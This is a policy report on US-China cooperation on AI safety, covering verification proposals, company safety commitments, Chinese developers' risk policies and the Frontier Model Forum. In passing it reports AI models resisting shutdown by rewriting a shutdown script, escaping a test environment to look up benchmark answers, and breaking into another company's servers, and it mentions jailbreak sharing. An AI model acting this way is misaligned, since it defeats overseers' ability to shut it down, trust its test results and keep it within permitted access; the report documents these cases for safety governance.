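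The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities sets out what scientists should study next. More than 100 participants from 11 countries met in Singapore in April 2025. They included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and academics from MIT, Stanford, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The organisers circulated a draft, revised it after written comments and discussion at the meeting, and kept the points that had broad support.

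The text sorts research into three groups: assessing the risks of AI systems, building systems that people can trust, and controlling systems after release. It also looks for subjects on which competitors would benefit from sharing results, as rival aircraft makers do when they share safety information. This is useful for planning a joint project, but none of the participants promised to fund one.

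### AIR Net

The International Research Network on AI Development and Governance (AIR Net) began in 2025 under the Alliance of International Science Organizations, an association linked to China's Belt and Road initiative. Its co-chairs are Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University. The network plans to meet regularly on chosen topics and to produce joint research and scientific reports.

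*The Role and Mission of Researchers in AI Development and Governance* (2025), a statement AIR Net issued at its launch, says researchers should take a long view, warn of ethical risks early, bring evidence to policymakers and help the public understand AI. Few governments or companies would object to any of this, and the statement sets out no experiment or timetable.

AIR Net's membership is also a poor fit for US-China work. Of the 30 expert members on the founding list, 22 have posts in mainland China or Hong Kong. The list has nobody from an American university or AI company. The closest is Renan Araujo of the American research institute IAPS. One member works at Shanghai AI Laboratory, but none is from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Zhipu. AIR Net could still help Chinese researchers meet colleagues from Brazil, Germany or Russia.

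Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh also led a more specific report for the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-hosted event, in November 2025. It proposed a UN-centred framework for managing frontier AI risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*.

### A test for choosing subjects

Universities and governments already screen research with foreign partners. They may check a partner's name against sanctions lists, ask about military links, or consult the list of goods and technologies under export control. Bucknall and colleagues think these checks pay too little attention to the technology itself. They therefore compared four kinds of technical safety work by asking whether cooperation could:

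- make AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways;
- help the rival's AI more than one's own;
- expose other national secrets, such as weak points in a power grid;
- give the rival an opening for sabotage or misuse.

Verification here means confirming a claim about an AI system or the computers it runs on. Protocols are written procedures and good practice, such as safety frameworks, common definitions of an AI incident, and standards for guarding model weights. This group also includes reviews of the evidence, such as the *International AI Safety Report*. Infrastructure covers the computers and software that safety researchers use, and evaluations are methods for testing models.

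| Risk | Verification | Protocols | Infrastructure | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More capable AI everywhere | Unlikely if the method only confirms a claim, though some mathematical methods may reveal new facts about a model | Very low when the text records existing knowledge | Possible, because ordinary AI research uses the same tools, but the added effect may be small | Unlikely directly, though developers may compete for high scores |
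| Greater gains for the rival | Avoidable if the claims cover only what both sides already know | Minimal on subjects that both sides understand | Possible, but partners who share a system may notice | Serious if the partners share ways to bring out a model's dangerous abilities |
| Exposure of secrets | Possible when the work involves chip designs or visits to data centres | Low if the partners avoid sensitive subjects | Possible if the work builds on national systems, unlikely for general testing software | Possible for tests of cyberattack skills, low for tests of false or biased answers |
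| Sabotage or misuse | A hidden flaw could let a rival fake compliance | No access to AI systems, but states may bend standards to their own advantage | Hidden flaws in shared tools, or misuse of shared computers | Low for joint test questions, higher if partners get access to models |

Protocols suit joint work because the partners mostly write down what they already know. Two companies can agree on what a safety framework should contain without giving each other access to their models. The danger is political, because governments and companies sometimes use international standards to favour their own industry. Bucknall and colleagues give a Chinese example but consider such abuse the exception.

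Verification does well for a different reason. A researcher who sets out to discover what data a developer used to train a model may learn something valuable to a competitor, but learns much less by only confirming that the model was trained on data the developer has named. The Open Skies Treaty worked on a similar principle, letting foreign aircraft photograph a country's territory only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

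Joint work on evaluations is more awkward because a good test has to find the most a model can do. At one time, telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks. A tester who shares a technique like that also shares a way to make models better. A test of a dangerous ability also gives anyone trying to build that ability a way to measure progress.

The case for protocols is stronger than the case for verification. Limiting three of the four verification risks depends on careful design, and inspectors in a data centre might see its security arrangements even if they came only to count chips. Conversely, some evaluation work, such as developing better methods for measuring false answers in several languages, looks safe. The choice of project within an area may therefore matter more than the choice of area. The paper also leaves the benefits of each kind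 of research for later work, so a low-risk subject on its list could still do little to reduce the danger.

### Safety research that helps a rival

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) explains why the United States might avoid technical work with China even when the subject is safety. Developers make models behave well using reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the answers they prefer. A government could use the same technique to make a model follow Communist Party ideology. Safety research on the internal workings of models has also inspired more efficient designs in a few cases, and these are especially useful to Chinese developers because they are short of advanced chips.

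RAND also worries that people might take more risks with a technology once it becomes safer, just as seatbelts and brakes let a driver go faster. If Chinese organisations could control their models better, they might put them into weapons or other critical systems sooner, while the models were still unreliable.

American officials faced this problem with permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. In the early 1960s the United States described the basic designs to the Soviet Union. Both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. The United States later withheld the technology from Pakistan, fearing that better control over launches would lead Pakistan to keep its weapons closer to readiness and so increase the overall danger.

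RAND also concludes that earlier contact between Soviet and American specialists made sharing easier, while the lack of such contact hindered cooperation with China and Pakistan. It therefore recommends that Americans get to know Chinese specialists now but keep mostly to non-technical subjects, such as risk management, red lines and incident reporting. Americans might also learn from China about incident reporting, which all three of its AI regulations at the time required in some form.

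One reply is that Chinese researchers will discover most of these techniques anyway. RAND partly agrees but argues that even a few months' lead could be important, especially if AI progress speeds up. The lead has shrunk. *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index put the best American model only 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026. A smaller lead leaves less to protect, though someone who thinks the next few months will be decisive may guard it more closely.

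The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) goes further and asks both countries to publish their latest research on alignment and control, meaning how to make models pursue the intended goals and restrain them if they don't. The Washington think tank argues that such knowledge gives no lasting competitive advantage, and that keeping it secret makes it more likely that somebody else will build an uncontrollable system. Even if only the Americans published, Chinese developers could use the results in open-weight models that people run worldwide.

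This is a good answer for research used mainly to detect or contain a misbehaving model, but it is less convincing for training techniques. Training a model to follow instructions better also makes it a better product, whereas a nuclear lock does not make a bomb more powerful. The comparison with Pakistan also has a weakness, because Chinese companies and agencies already use AI widely, and withholding safety methods may only make those systems less safe.

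### A joint paper on verification

On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by 12 Chinese and Western scholars. They include Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-chairs AIR Net; Saad Siddiqui and Sören Mindermann, who helped devise the four-risk test; and Jeffrey Ding, who wrote a study of how countries shared nuclear locks.

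The authors begin with lessons from past cooperation and then discuss how to turn a general aim into a claim that someone can check. "Develop AI responsibly" is too vague. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* gives examples of claims that would be specific enough:

- a group of computers is only running finished models, not training new ones;
- the model in use is the same one that passed certain safety tests;
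- a training run is following the code and data that the parties agreed on.

Shih and colleagues describe oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as three complementary approaches to checking claims. Earlier proposals show what each might involve. Oversight could mean audits or data-centre inspections. A developer could prove cryptographically that it trained a model on the data it declared, without disclosing the data. For infrastructure, the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes special-purpose checking hardware in data centres, combined with a data centre that both sides have verified and can use for confidential calculations.

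No single verification method is likely to be enough. Inspectors can look only where the host lets them, and a proof about one training run does not rule out another run elsewhere. Hardware-based checks could cover more, but both countries would have to trust the people who designed and made the hardware.

For that reason, Shih and colleagues also consider what would make research on these tools trustworthy to both sides. They conclude that practical arrangements will need more testing and the involvement of public authorities and industry. Work by Bucknall and colleagues suggests more specific conditions. Specialists from both countries should take part from the early stages, because each side will want to understand every component the final check depends on. They should publish the code and pay outsiders to find flaws, which would make a backdoor harder to hide. It would also help if the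 checking device worked without detailed knowledge of either country's chips.

Engineers have started to test parts of this. Amodo, a hardware firm, is building a pilot that records the traffic through a rack of AI chips so that a checker can repeat some of the calculations and compare the results. Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat such methods and publishes its findings, including the failures. Both firms stand to gain if governments adopt verification, so the attacking team's results will be better evidence than the firms' own optimistic claims. Neither project is a joint US-China test comparable to the US-Soviet Joint Verification Experiment of 1988.

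Some cooperation could go ahead without any of these tools. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) published a proposal for "AI safety in parallel", in which each country improves its own precautions without waiting for a binding agreement, which the author thinks is probably out of reach for now. This would suit precautions a country wants for its own protection, but it would not work for a slowdown, because a developer that slows down loses ground if its rivals secretly carry on.

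### The staff letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading Western AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, about using AI to develop better AI. They feared this could speed up progress until people no longer understood or controlled the results. The week before, OpenAI had revealed that one of its models had broken into the servers of another company, Hugging Face.

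The letter says the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026) and asks the American government to support an international effort to develop them. It does not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories wanted companies and governments to have that option because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, according to the text quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

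The letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). They included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. *Pacing the Frontier*, an unofficial copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026), counts 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. That leaves 18 from all other employers, including at least ten from Thinking Machines, Inherent, Microsoft or Amazon. The total later passed 1,300, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies.

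The verification paper deals with much the same problem as the letter. Bessent said in September that America could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". A reliable way to check would let each government find out whether the other had kept a promise, though it would not make China willing to pause. It might also meet a Chinese demand. Before the September talks, the state broadcaster CCTV said in a post that the United States must first prove that any rules would bind its own companies equally. Checks on both countries' developers would be one way to prove this.

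It is unclear whether anyone at a Chinese laboratory answered the letter. Writing the next day, Hajdari mentioned no reply from one and found no sign that Beijing wanted to slow down. The better-known Chinese reactions came later, after Amodei and other American executives had called for an actual slowdown. Lee (2026) reported in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering". Qi (2026) reported in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* that experts quoted in the state-run Global Times thought Americans on both sides of the argument wanted to contain China.

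Gao Wen came closer to giving a laboratory's view. He directs Peng Cheng Laboratory, a research institute in Shenzhen, and advises the government on AI strategy. "Development is paramount," he told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, according to *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026). Gao wanted regulation to make AI systems trustworthy without holding the technology back. However, he was responding to a proposal from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic that went further than the staff letter, so a person could agree with him and still support research into verification.

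Chinese developers are thinking about AI that improves itself. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea". In mid-November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival, though it did not call for a slowdown. Engineers at Zhipu or Tencent would therefore recognise the problem in the American letter. Signing something similar would be politically riskier for them than for their American colleagues, now that China's foreign ministry has condemned the idea of slowing down. Joint work on verification methods would be easier for them to defend, since it commits nobody to a particular pace.

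## Safety commitments by Western and Chinese companies

AI companies can also adopt precautions without working with anyone abroad. In 2024 they made two sets of public promises about dangerous models, one at a summit in Seoul and one through a Chinese industry body. The Seoul signatories promised more, but several missed their first deadline, including Zhipu, the only Chinese company among the original 16. In the second half of 2026, Zhipu delayed the release of a model's weights, Moonshot AI reduced a model's hacking ability, and DeepSeek set conditions for its future releases. Moonshot had not originally signed either set of promises.

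### What the companies promised

On 21 May 2024, the first day of the Seoul summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The companies included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The UK government called the agreement a world first and stressed that companies from China and the Middle East had joined. More companies had signed by February 2025.

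Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) sets out what the frameworks should contain. A company had to define thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, explain how it chose them and give examples. If it could not keep a model's risks below the thresholds, it would not develop or release the model.

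The companies also agreed to share details that were too sensitive to publish with trusted parties, such as their "home governments". Zhipu could therefore share them with the Chinese government and OpenAI with the US government, and neither had to give a rival access to its systems. This made the commitments easier to sign, but it left each company to learn about the other's conduct mainly from what the other chose to publish.

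In January 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the absence of most Chinese companies from the Seoul list as a substantial limitation. Seventeen Chinese companies had made their own commitments in December 2024 through the AI Industry Alliance, which belongs to CAICT, the government-affiliated telecommunications academy. The signatories included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, ByteDance's cloud business and Zhipu, the only company on both original lists.

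The Chinese commitments share the general outline of those made in Seoul, but their full text (China AI Industry Alliance, 2024) is much weaker on what a company must do when a model is dangerous. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* overstates the similarity when it says the Chinese commitments closely mirror the Seoul ones.

| Subject | Seoul, May 2024 | AI Industry Alliance, December 2024 |
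|---|---|---|
| Testing | Assess severe risks before release and, where appropriate, before and during training | Have experts try to make models misbehave before each release or update; for large models, give priority to reliability in fields such as health care, finance and law |
| Danger thresholds | Define intolerable risk, with reasons and examples | Set "realistic" risk baselines |
| Security | Protect unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders | Protect training data, users' data and the systems that run the models |
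| Outside scrutiny | Report publicly on progress, tell the home government more, and explain what part outsiders play, if any | Disclose safety measures and models' limits, and accept oversight by "all stakeholders" |
| After a breach | Follow a procedure set in advance; in the extreme case, do not develop or release the model | Have an emergency plan for security incidents in infrastructure |

A company could keep all six Chinese commitments without ever withholding a model. The Chinese text does have some strengths. Its signatories promised suitable safety measures for open-source projects, which the Seoul commitments do not address. They also promised to research "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and to learn from security incidents.

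Neither text includes a penalty for a company that breaks its commitments. They also let companies set their own limits, so two signatories could test the same model, reach opposite decisions about releasing it, and both claim to have complied.

Members of CnAISDA, the network that represents China in dealings with foreign AI safety institutes, later launched its *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* in Chinese and English, with CAICT in charge. The framework's preamble is almost identical to that of the 2024 Chinese commitments.

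### The Western record

The Paris deadline was the first clear test of the Seoul promises. In March 2025, METR, an American group that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks, including ten of the original 16 signatories (METR, 2025). The other six signatories were not on its list and were therefore late: Zhipu from China, IBM and Inflection AI from America, Mistral AI from France, Samsung from South Korea and the Technology Innovation Institute from Abu Dhabi.

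The frameworks also differed in substance. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found thresholds based on a model's abilities in nine of them and measures to protect model weights in 11. A framework without ability thresholds could still meet the Seoul promise, which allowed companies to define thresholds in other ways, such as by estimating risk. xAI later took a similar approach in its August 2025 framework, which included thresholds for the deaths and economic damage that malicious use might cause.

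Commitments to pause are the hardest to keep, and Western companies' record on them is mixed. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026), the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, told Google DeepMind to "reverse the backsliding on pause commitments". The institute also found it unclear which body inside the company could halt a release without executives' agreement.

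Two other Seoul signatories did delay training in late 2026. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* ("DeepSeek issues AI risk policy, open release of its strongest models to face stricter review") (刘, 2026) reports that OpenAI revealed on 18 November that it had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards. Anthropic moved the start of training for its next generation of models from November to January to allow more time for safeguards. Delaying was a real sacrifice in a fast-moving market, but it does not show that either company would stop indefinitely if the safeguards never proved good enough.

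Some of these promises are also becoming less voluntary. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) assessed the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria because new laws increasingly use such documents to hold companies to account. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2025) compared Chinese rules with the EU's code of practice and American state laws, and argues that governments are converging on such policies. If this is right, a company that wants to sell its models abroad will have a reason to write a framework even if it signed nothing in 2024.

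### Frameworks and test results in China

For most of this period, the leading Chinese developers had no public framework to compare with the Western ones. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) found none from DeepSeek, Alibaba's cloud business or Zhipu. Zhipu was by then nine months past its Seoul deadline for publishing one.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, and Concordia AI, a consultancy, published the first version of the most detailed Chinese framework in 2025. It analyzes risks by where people will use a model, who or what might cause harm, and which of the model's abilities would make the harm possible. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the laboratory applied this method to seven risks, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception, and models that copy themselves. Liu,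 Yu and colleagues updated the assessment under the same title in February 2026.

Developers have been less open about their test results. CAICT tests Chinese models with help from the AI Industry Alliance, and in July 2025 it released evaluations of 15 models from three companies. The tests identified serious risks, but CAICT reported most results without naming the models, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Anonymity probably makes companies more willing to take part, but it prevents customers and foreign developers from seeing which companies kept their promise to test their models properly.

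Concordia AI monitors frontier models and publishes its findings. In May 2026, its newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, it reported that Concordia AI's measures of risk had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Companies were therefore adding precautions, but not fast enough to keep up with the growing danger of their models.

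Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, based on conversations around the World AI Conference in Shanghai, offers one explanation. Chinese laboratories generally treated safety as a matter of complying with regulation, and regulators cared most about information security and politically sensitive content. Several people also blamed American chip controls for leaving laboratories with too little computing power for safety tests. This is plausible, since testing and training compete for the same chips, but it also suits people who want the controls lifted. Moonshot, at least, had enough computing power in 2026 to train a second version of a model just to test the effect of a safety measure.

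### Zhipu's delay and Moonshot's cuts

In August 2026 Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, warned that its model GLM-5.3 was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It delayed the release of the weights by two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks is a short time to repair software the model might attack, but the delay let Zhipu look for problems while it could still change the model.

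Moonshot went further in October with Kimi K3.1 Pro. It removed cyberattack-related material from the model's training data and simulated reinforcement learning tasks, while trying to preserve ordinary coding skills. It measured the effect by comparing the model with a similar version trained without these cuts. In Moonshot's own test, the models had to find and exploit flaws in real software.

| Model | Tasks solved |
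|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The figures come from *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The cuts removed about a sixth of Kimi K3.1 Pro's improvement in hacking over Kimi K3, so the released model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor. Coding and hacking require many of the same skills, which limits how much a developer can reduce hacking ability by removing training data. People who download the weights can also train the model on hacking material.

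Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to advance the "absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026). This aim was more modest than making the model harmless. The cuts achieved it, because the released version stayed below DeepSeek's open-weight model, which the uncut version would have beaten.

Moonshot had several possible motives. In August, Kimi K3 had drawn scrutiny for escaping from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. A week before the October release, the Chinese government had proposed banning the export of technology that uses AI to generate malicious software and restricting AI tools for finding security flaws. An open-weight model with strong hacking skills might have attracted regulators' attention. Moonshot belonged to neither original group of signatories, but its precaution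 was more specific than the Chinese commitments required.

### DeepSeek's risk policy

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risks. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological dangers, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the policy refers to red lines in the second version of the framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. This is fairly good evidence that a framework written by a research institute and a small consultancy can influence a leading developer. European regulation may have influenced the policy too, since the EU's code of practice also uses the term "systemic risk".

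DeepSeek will approve a model's online service and the release of its weights separately. Before releasing weights, it will place the model in one of three tiers for each of the four dangers:

- **L1:** the model is weaker than the strongest open-weight model already available. DeepSeek may release it after the standard safety assessment.
- **L2:** the model equals or exceeds the strongest open-weight model but has not reached the level of the leading closed ones. DeepSeek must compare its risks with the red lines, reduce them and consider a phased release. Its ethics committee must also approve.
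- **L3:** the model equals or exceeds the leading closed models. DeepSeek may release the weights only if the remaining risk is clearly below the red lines, with the reasons recorded internally, and the committee approves.

DeepSeek may pause a model's release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous ability if the remaining risk is unacceptable, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026) ("DeepSeek issues AI systemic risk policy and sets red lines for open release of high-risk models").

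All models proposed for open release must be tested without the filters that protect DeepSeek's online service, because the downloaded weights do not include those filters. In a recent Concordia AI test, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite the script meant to shut it down in 12 per cent of cases with the provider's safeguards on and 40 per cent with them off. Earlier tests by a Chinese safety group found that DeepSeek's latest model had stronger controls than previous ones but could still disable shutdown software, as AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported in October.

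The policy also addresses a weakness pointed out by Stephen Casper, who worked on the *International AI Safety Report*. Xu quotes him as saying that the main bottlenecks for open models include "risk management and risk governance" as well as technical problems. DeepSeek now has a procedure and a committee for deciding when to withhold weights, neither of which the Chinese industry commitments required.

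The main flaw in DeepSeek's lowest tier is that it depends on what competitors have already released. The reasoning is that a weaker model gives attackers little they could not already download. But each time another developer releases a stronger open-weight model, DeepSeek can release a more dangerous model of its own without checking it against the red lines. Moonshot's standard has the same problem. If every company stays just below the strongest model available, one careless release can raise the limit for all.

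Outsiders will also find it hard to check DeepSeek's decisions. The company relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and has not promised to publish its full analysis of the most capable models. The ethics committee has at least seven members from management and teams such as security, law and product, with outside experts invited when necessary, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. DeepSeek does promise to keep its safety testers separate from the staff who manage releases. It will also state in each future model's documentation which risks it assessed and why it decided to publish. The first such statements will give a better idea of how strict the policy is.

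### The case for safety in parallel

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Matt Sheehan (2026) argues for "AI safety in parallel", which would build on this kind of separate action. He thinks the most important decisions will be domestic, and that each country should reduce the risks to its own security whatever the other does. He argues that the two countries should still talk, because each can learn safety methods from the other and find out what precautions the other takes.

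Sheehan rejects a bargain in which China does more on safety in return for American chips. He thinks a government that treats safety as a concession will do the work half-heartedly, and that the Americans should walk away if such a bargain is all China wants. He suggests deciding whether to share a safety method by weighing how much safer it makes a model against how much more capable. If a technique made a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable, America should probably want even its adversaries to use it, though nobody can measure safety that precisely. America could also learn from China, whose regulators have run a system of compulsory registration and testing for several years.

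This approach requires little trust. Sheehan argues that a detailed conversation soon reveals whether the other side has thought about a danger and worked on safeguards, so the Americans need not simply believe a Chinese official who says China takes it seriously. That seems right, since it is hard to keep giving specialists vague answers. Sheehan accepts, however, that understanding a risk does not guarantee action.

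Some Chinese statements suggest that Beijing could accept such an arrangement. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reported that before the May 2026 summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, called for a "race to the top" on safety. In the same survey of Chinese views, Cai Cuihong warned against using AI security as an excuse to restrict open-source models and scientific exchange. Parallel action would leave China free to keep releasing open weights under its own rules. Beijing may find the ban on bargaining harder to accept. Several people told the Asia Society that the goodwill gesture they most wanted from Washington was to take Chinese organisations off the Entity List, the American list of foreign bodies that need a licence to receive controlled technology.

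Events since August 2026 support Sheehan's main claim. Zhipu, Moonshot, OpenAI and Anthropic each withheld something, and none is known to have received a promise from a foreign competitor in return. Companies evidently take some precautions for their own reasons, such as to avoid a scandal or satisfy their government.

But the Chinese companies gave up fairly little by taking precautions. Zhipu lost two weeks, and Moonshot tried to keep the coding skills that its customers pay for. Anthropic probably gave up more by postponing for about two months. A much longer delay would be riskier, because a rival could use the time to overtake it. Anthropic might learn from parallel exchanges how DeepSeek tests for loss of control, but not whether DeepSeek was training a larger model in the meantime.

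Sheehan's proposal is more useful for a simpler problem. Leaders who know nothing about the other country's safeguards tend to assume there are none, and DeepSeek's policy gives Americans a reason to drop that assumption. Americans could still reasonably fear that DeepSeek would keep training while others paused, and Sheehan acknowledges that his approach may not be enough.

Open weights make some Chinese precautions easier to check than American ones. Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro and test its hacking ability, although outsiders cannot tell what stronger versions Moonshot keeps for itself. Chinese developers have no similar way to confirm that Anthropic postponed its training. If they suspect that American companies talk about restraint but continue development in private, parallel action gives them little reason to change their minds.

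Tests that both countries accept could provide better evidence about finished models. Zhou Bowen, director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, has proposed exploring ways for countries to recognise each other's evaluation results, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. An American company could then accept a Chinese test of a Chinese model without access to the developer's systems. The two countries would first have to agree on the method, and CAICT would have to start naming the models it tests.

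## Two industry bodies, the Partnership on AI and the Frontier Model Forum

A consortium could give Western and Chinese developers a permanent place to agree on tests and warn one another of dangers. The Partnership on AI, a Western body, admitted the Chinese search company Baidu in 2018, but Baidu left in 2020. The Frontier Model Forum, which leading American developers founded in 2023, has never had a Chinese member. In 2026, three of its members began using it to detect Chinese companies that train models on the outputs of American models.

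### Baidu's membership of the Partnership on AI

Google, Facebook, Amazon, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 to work out good practice for the technology. Two years later it had more than 70 member organisations, according to Silicon Republic's *Baidu becomes first Chinese company to join US-led AI ethics group*. The Verge (2018) reported that members made no legally binding promises but had to "believe in and endeavor to uphold" eight principles.

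Baidu joined the Partnership on AI on 16 October 2018 as its first member from mainland China. The US and China were in a trade war at the time, and China banned some of Baidu's new partners, as CNN (2018) pointed out. Terah Lyons, who ran the Partnership, said any conversation about the future of AI without China was incomplete. In its announcement, the Partnership promised to add more Chinese members and said Baidu's AI leaders would join its working groups. One of the three groups dealt with safety-critical AI, and the others with fairness and jobs.

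It is hard to tell what Baidu did in the Partnership on AI. *Baidu Breaks Off an AI Alliance Amid Strained US-China Ties* (Knight, 2020) reports that Baidu left in June 2020 but mentions no study or standard it helped produce. Lyons said Baidu had blamed a weaker financial outlook and hoped to rejoin in 2021, while Baidu said it was still discussing renewal.

Knight estimated from the Partnership's accounts that each company paid a fee in the low to mid six figures, which Baidu could easily afford with 2019 revenue of $15.4 billion. A company cutting costs may still drop a small expense that brings it little, so the financial explanation could be true and also show how little Baidu valued its membership.

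Politics may have contributed. Paul Triolo of the consultancy Eurasia Group told Knight that China and AI "became a hot potato" after Baidu joined. The US government had tightened trade restrictions on several Chinese AI companies, though not on Baidu. No other Chinese company had joined the Partnership.

The clearest later connection is Ya-Qin Zhang, the Baidu president who welcomed the membership in 2018 and co-founded the International Dialogues on AI Safety five years later. He might have done so even if Baidu had never joined. The Partnership itself gave Baidu little reason to stay, since Baidu could read its published advice without paying a fee. A company would have more reason to stay in a body that gave it warnings it could not get elsewhere.

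### Conditions for joining the Forum

The Frontier Model Forum offers its members such warnings. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The dated list in the Forum's *Publications* shows no new member since. The member companies pay for the Forum through fees, and their representatives sit on its board. According to its *Our mission*, the Forum concentrates on severe dangers such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks.

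The entry conditions in the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* do not mention nationality. A company must:

- show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale;
- publicly acknowledge that such models endanger public safety and society, and publish guidelines for assessing and reducing the risks;
- have safety reviews that can delay or suspend a model's deployment;
- support safety research, including tests by outsiders;
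- take part in the Forum's work and help to fund it for at least three years.

For membership, a frontier model is one that outperforms every model in wide use for a year or more. A developer can therefore be some months behind the leaders and still qualify. The best Chinese developers could probably meet this standard, since the gap between the best American and Chinese models was small by March 2026.

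Chinese companies' lack of public safety frameworks used to be a bigger obstacle. DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 fills much of that gap, though the company would still need to show that it supports independent research. A Chinese company could therefore come close to meeting the formal requirements for membership. But the existing members would also have to want it to join, and even xAI, a leading American developer, is not a member.

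### What the members tell each other

In March 2025 all the Forum's members signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. Their specialists and lawyers had spent the previous year deciding what it should cover. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes three kinds of information, which only members could receive:

- **Vulnerabilities** are weaknesses in a model or its safeguards. They include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, and harmful material that someone has planted in training data.
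- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or to manipulate them. Members can share who the attackers may be, how they work and what technical traces they leave.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make chemical or biological weapons, mounting cyberattacks or acting without human control.

If Anthropic finds a prompt that makes its Claude model explain how to grow a dangerous virus, it can send the prompt to the other five companies. Their staff can then test it on their own models and fix any that fail, without waiting for an attacker to discover the same trick. Before the agreement, the Forum had already helped researchers at one company alert those at other companies when Anthropic published work on jailbreaks.

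According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), recipients may use shared information only for listed purposes, such as testing models, strengthening safeguards and preparing for incidents. This rule is meant to stop a company from using a warning about a competitor's model for commercial advantage. The Forum also built legal and technical systems to protect trade secrets and comply with competition law.

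By February 2026 the members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve harmless or harmful purposes. The Forum says the exchange made members' models safer but does not say how many weaknesses the members fixed, so outsiders cannot judge how much difference it made.

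The same update announced a plan to try sharing with companies outside the Forum, "starting with other frontier AI companies". It named none and did not rule out Chinese ones. A week later, a dispute over distillation made including Chinese companies seem much less likely.

### The accusations of distillation

Developers often use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is about companies training on a competitor's outputs in breach of its terms, a practice the American companies call adversarial distillation. According to Just Security, OpenAI told the House of Representatives' China committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' outputs.

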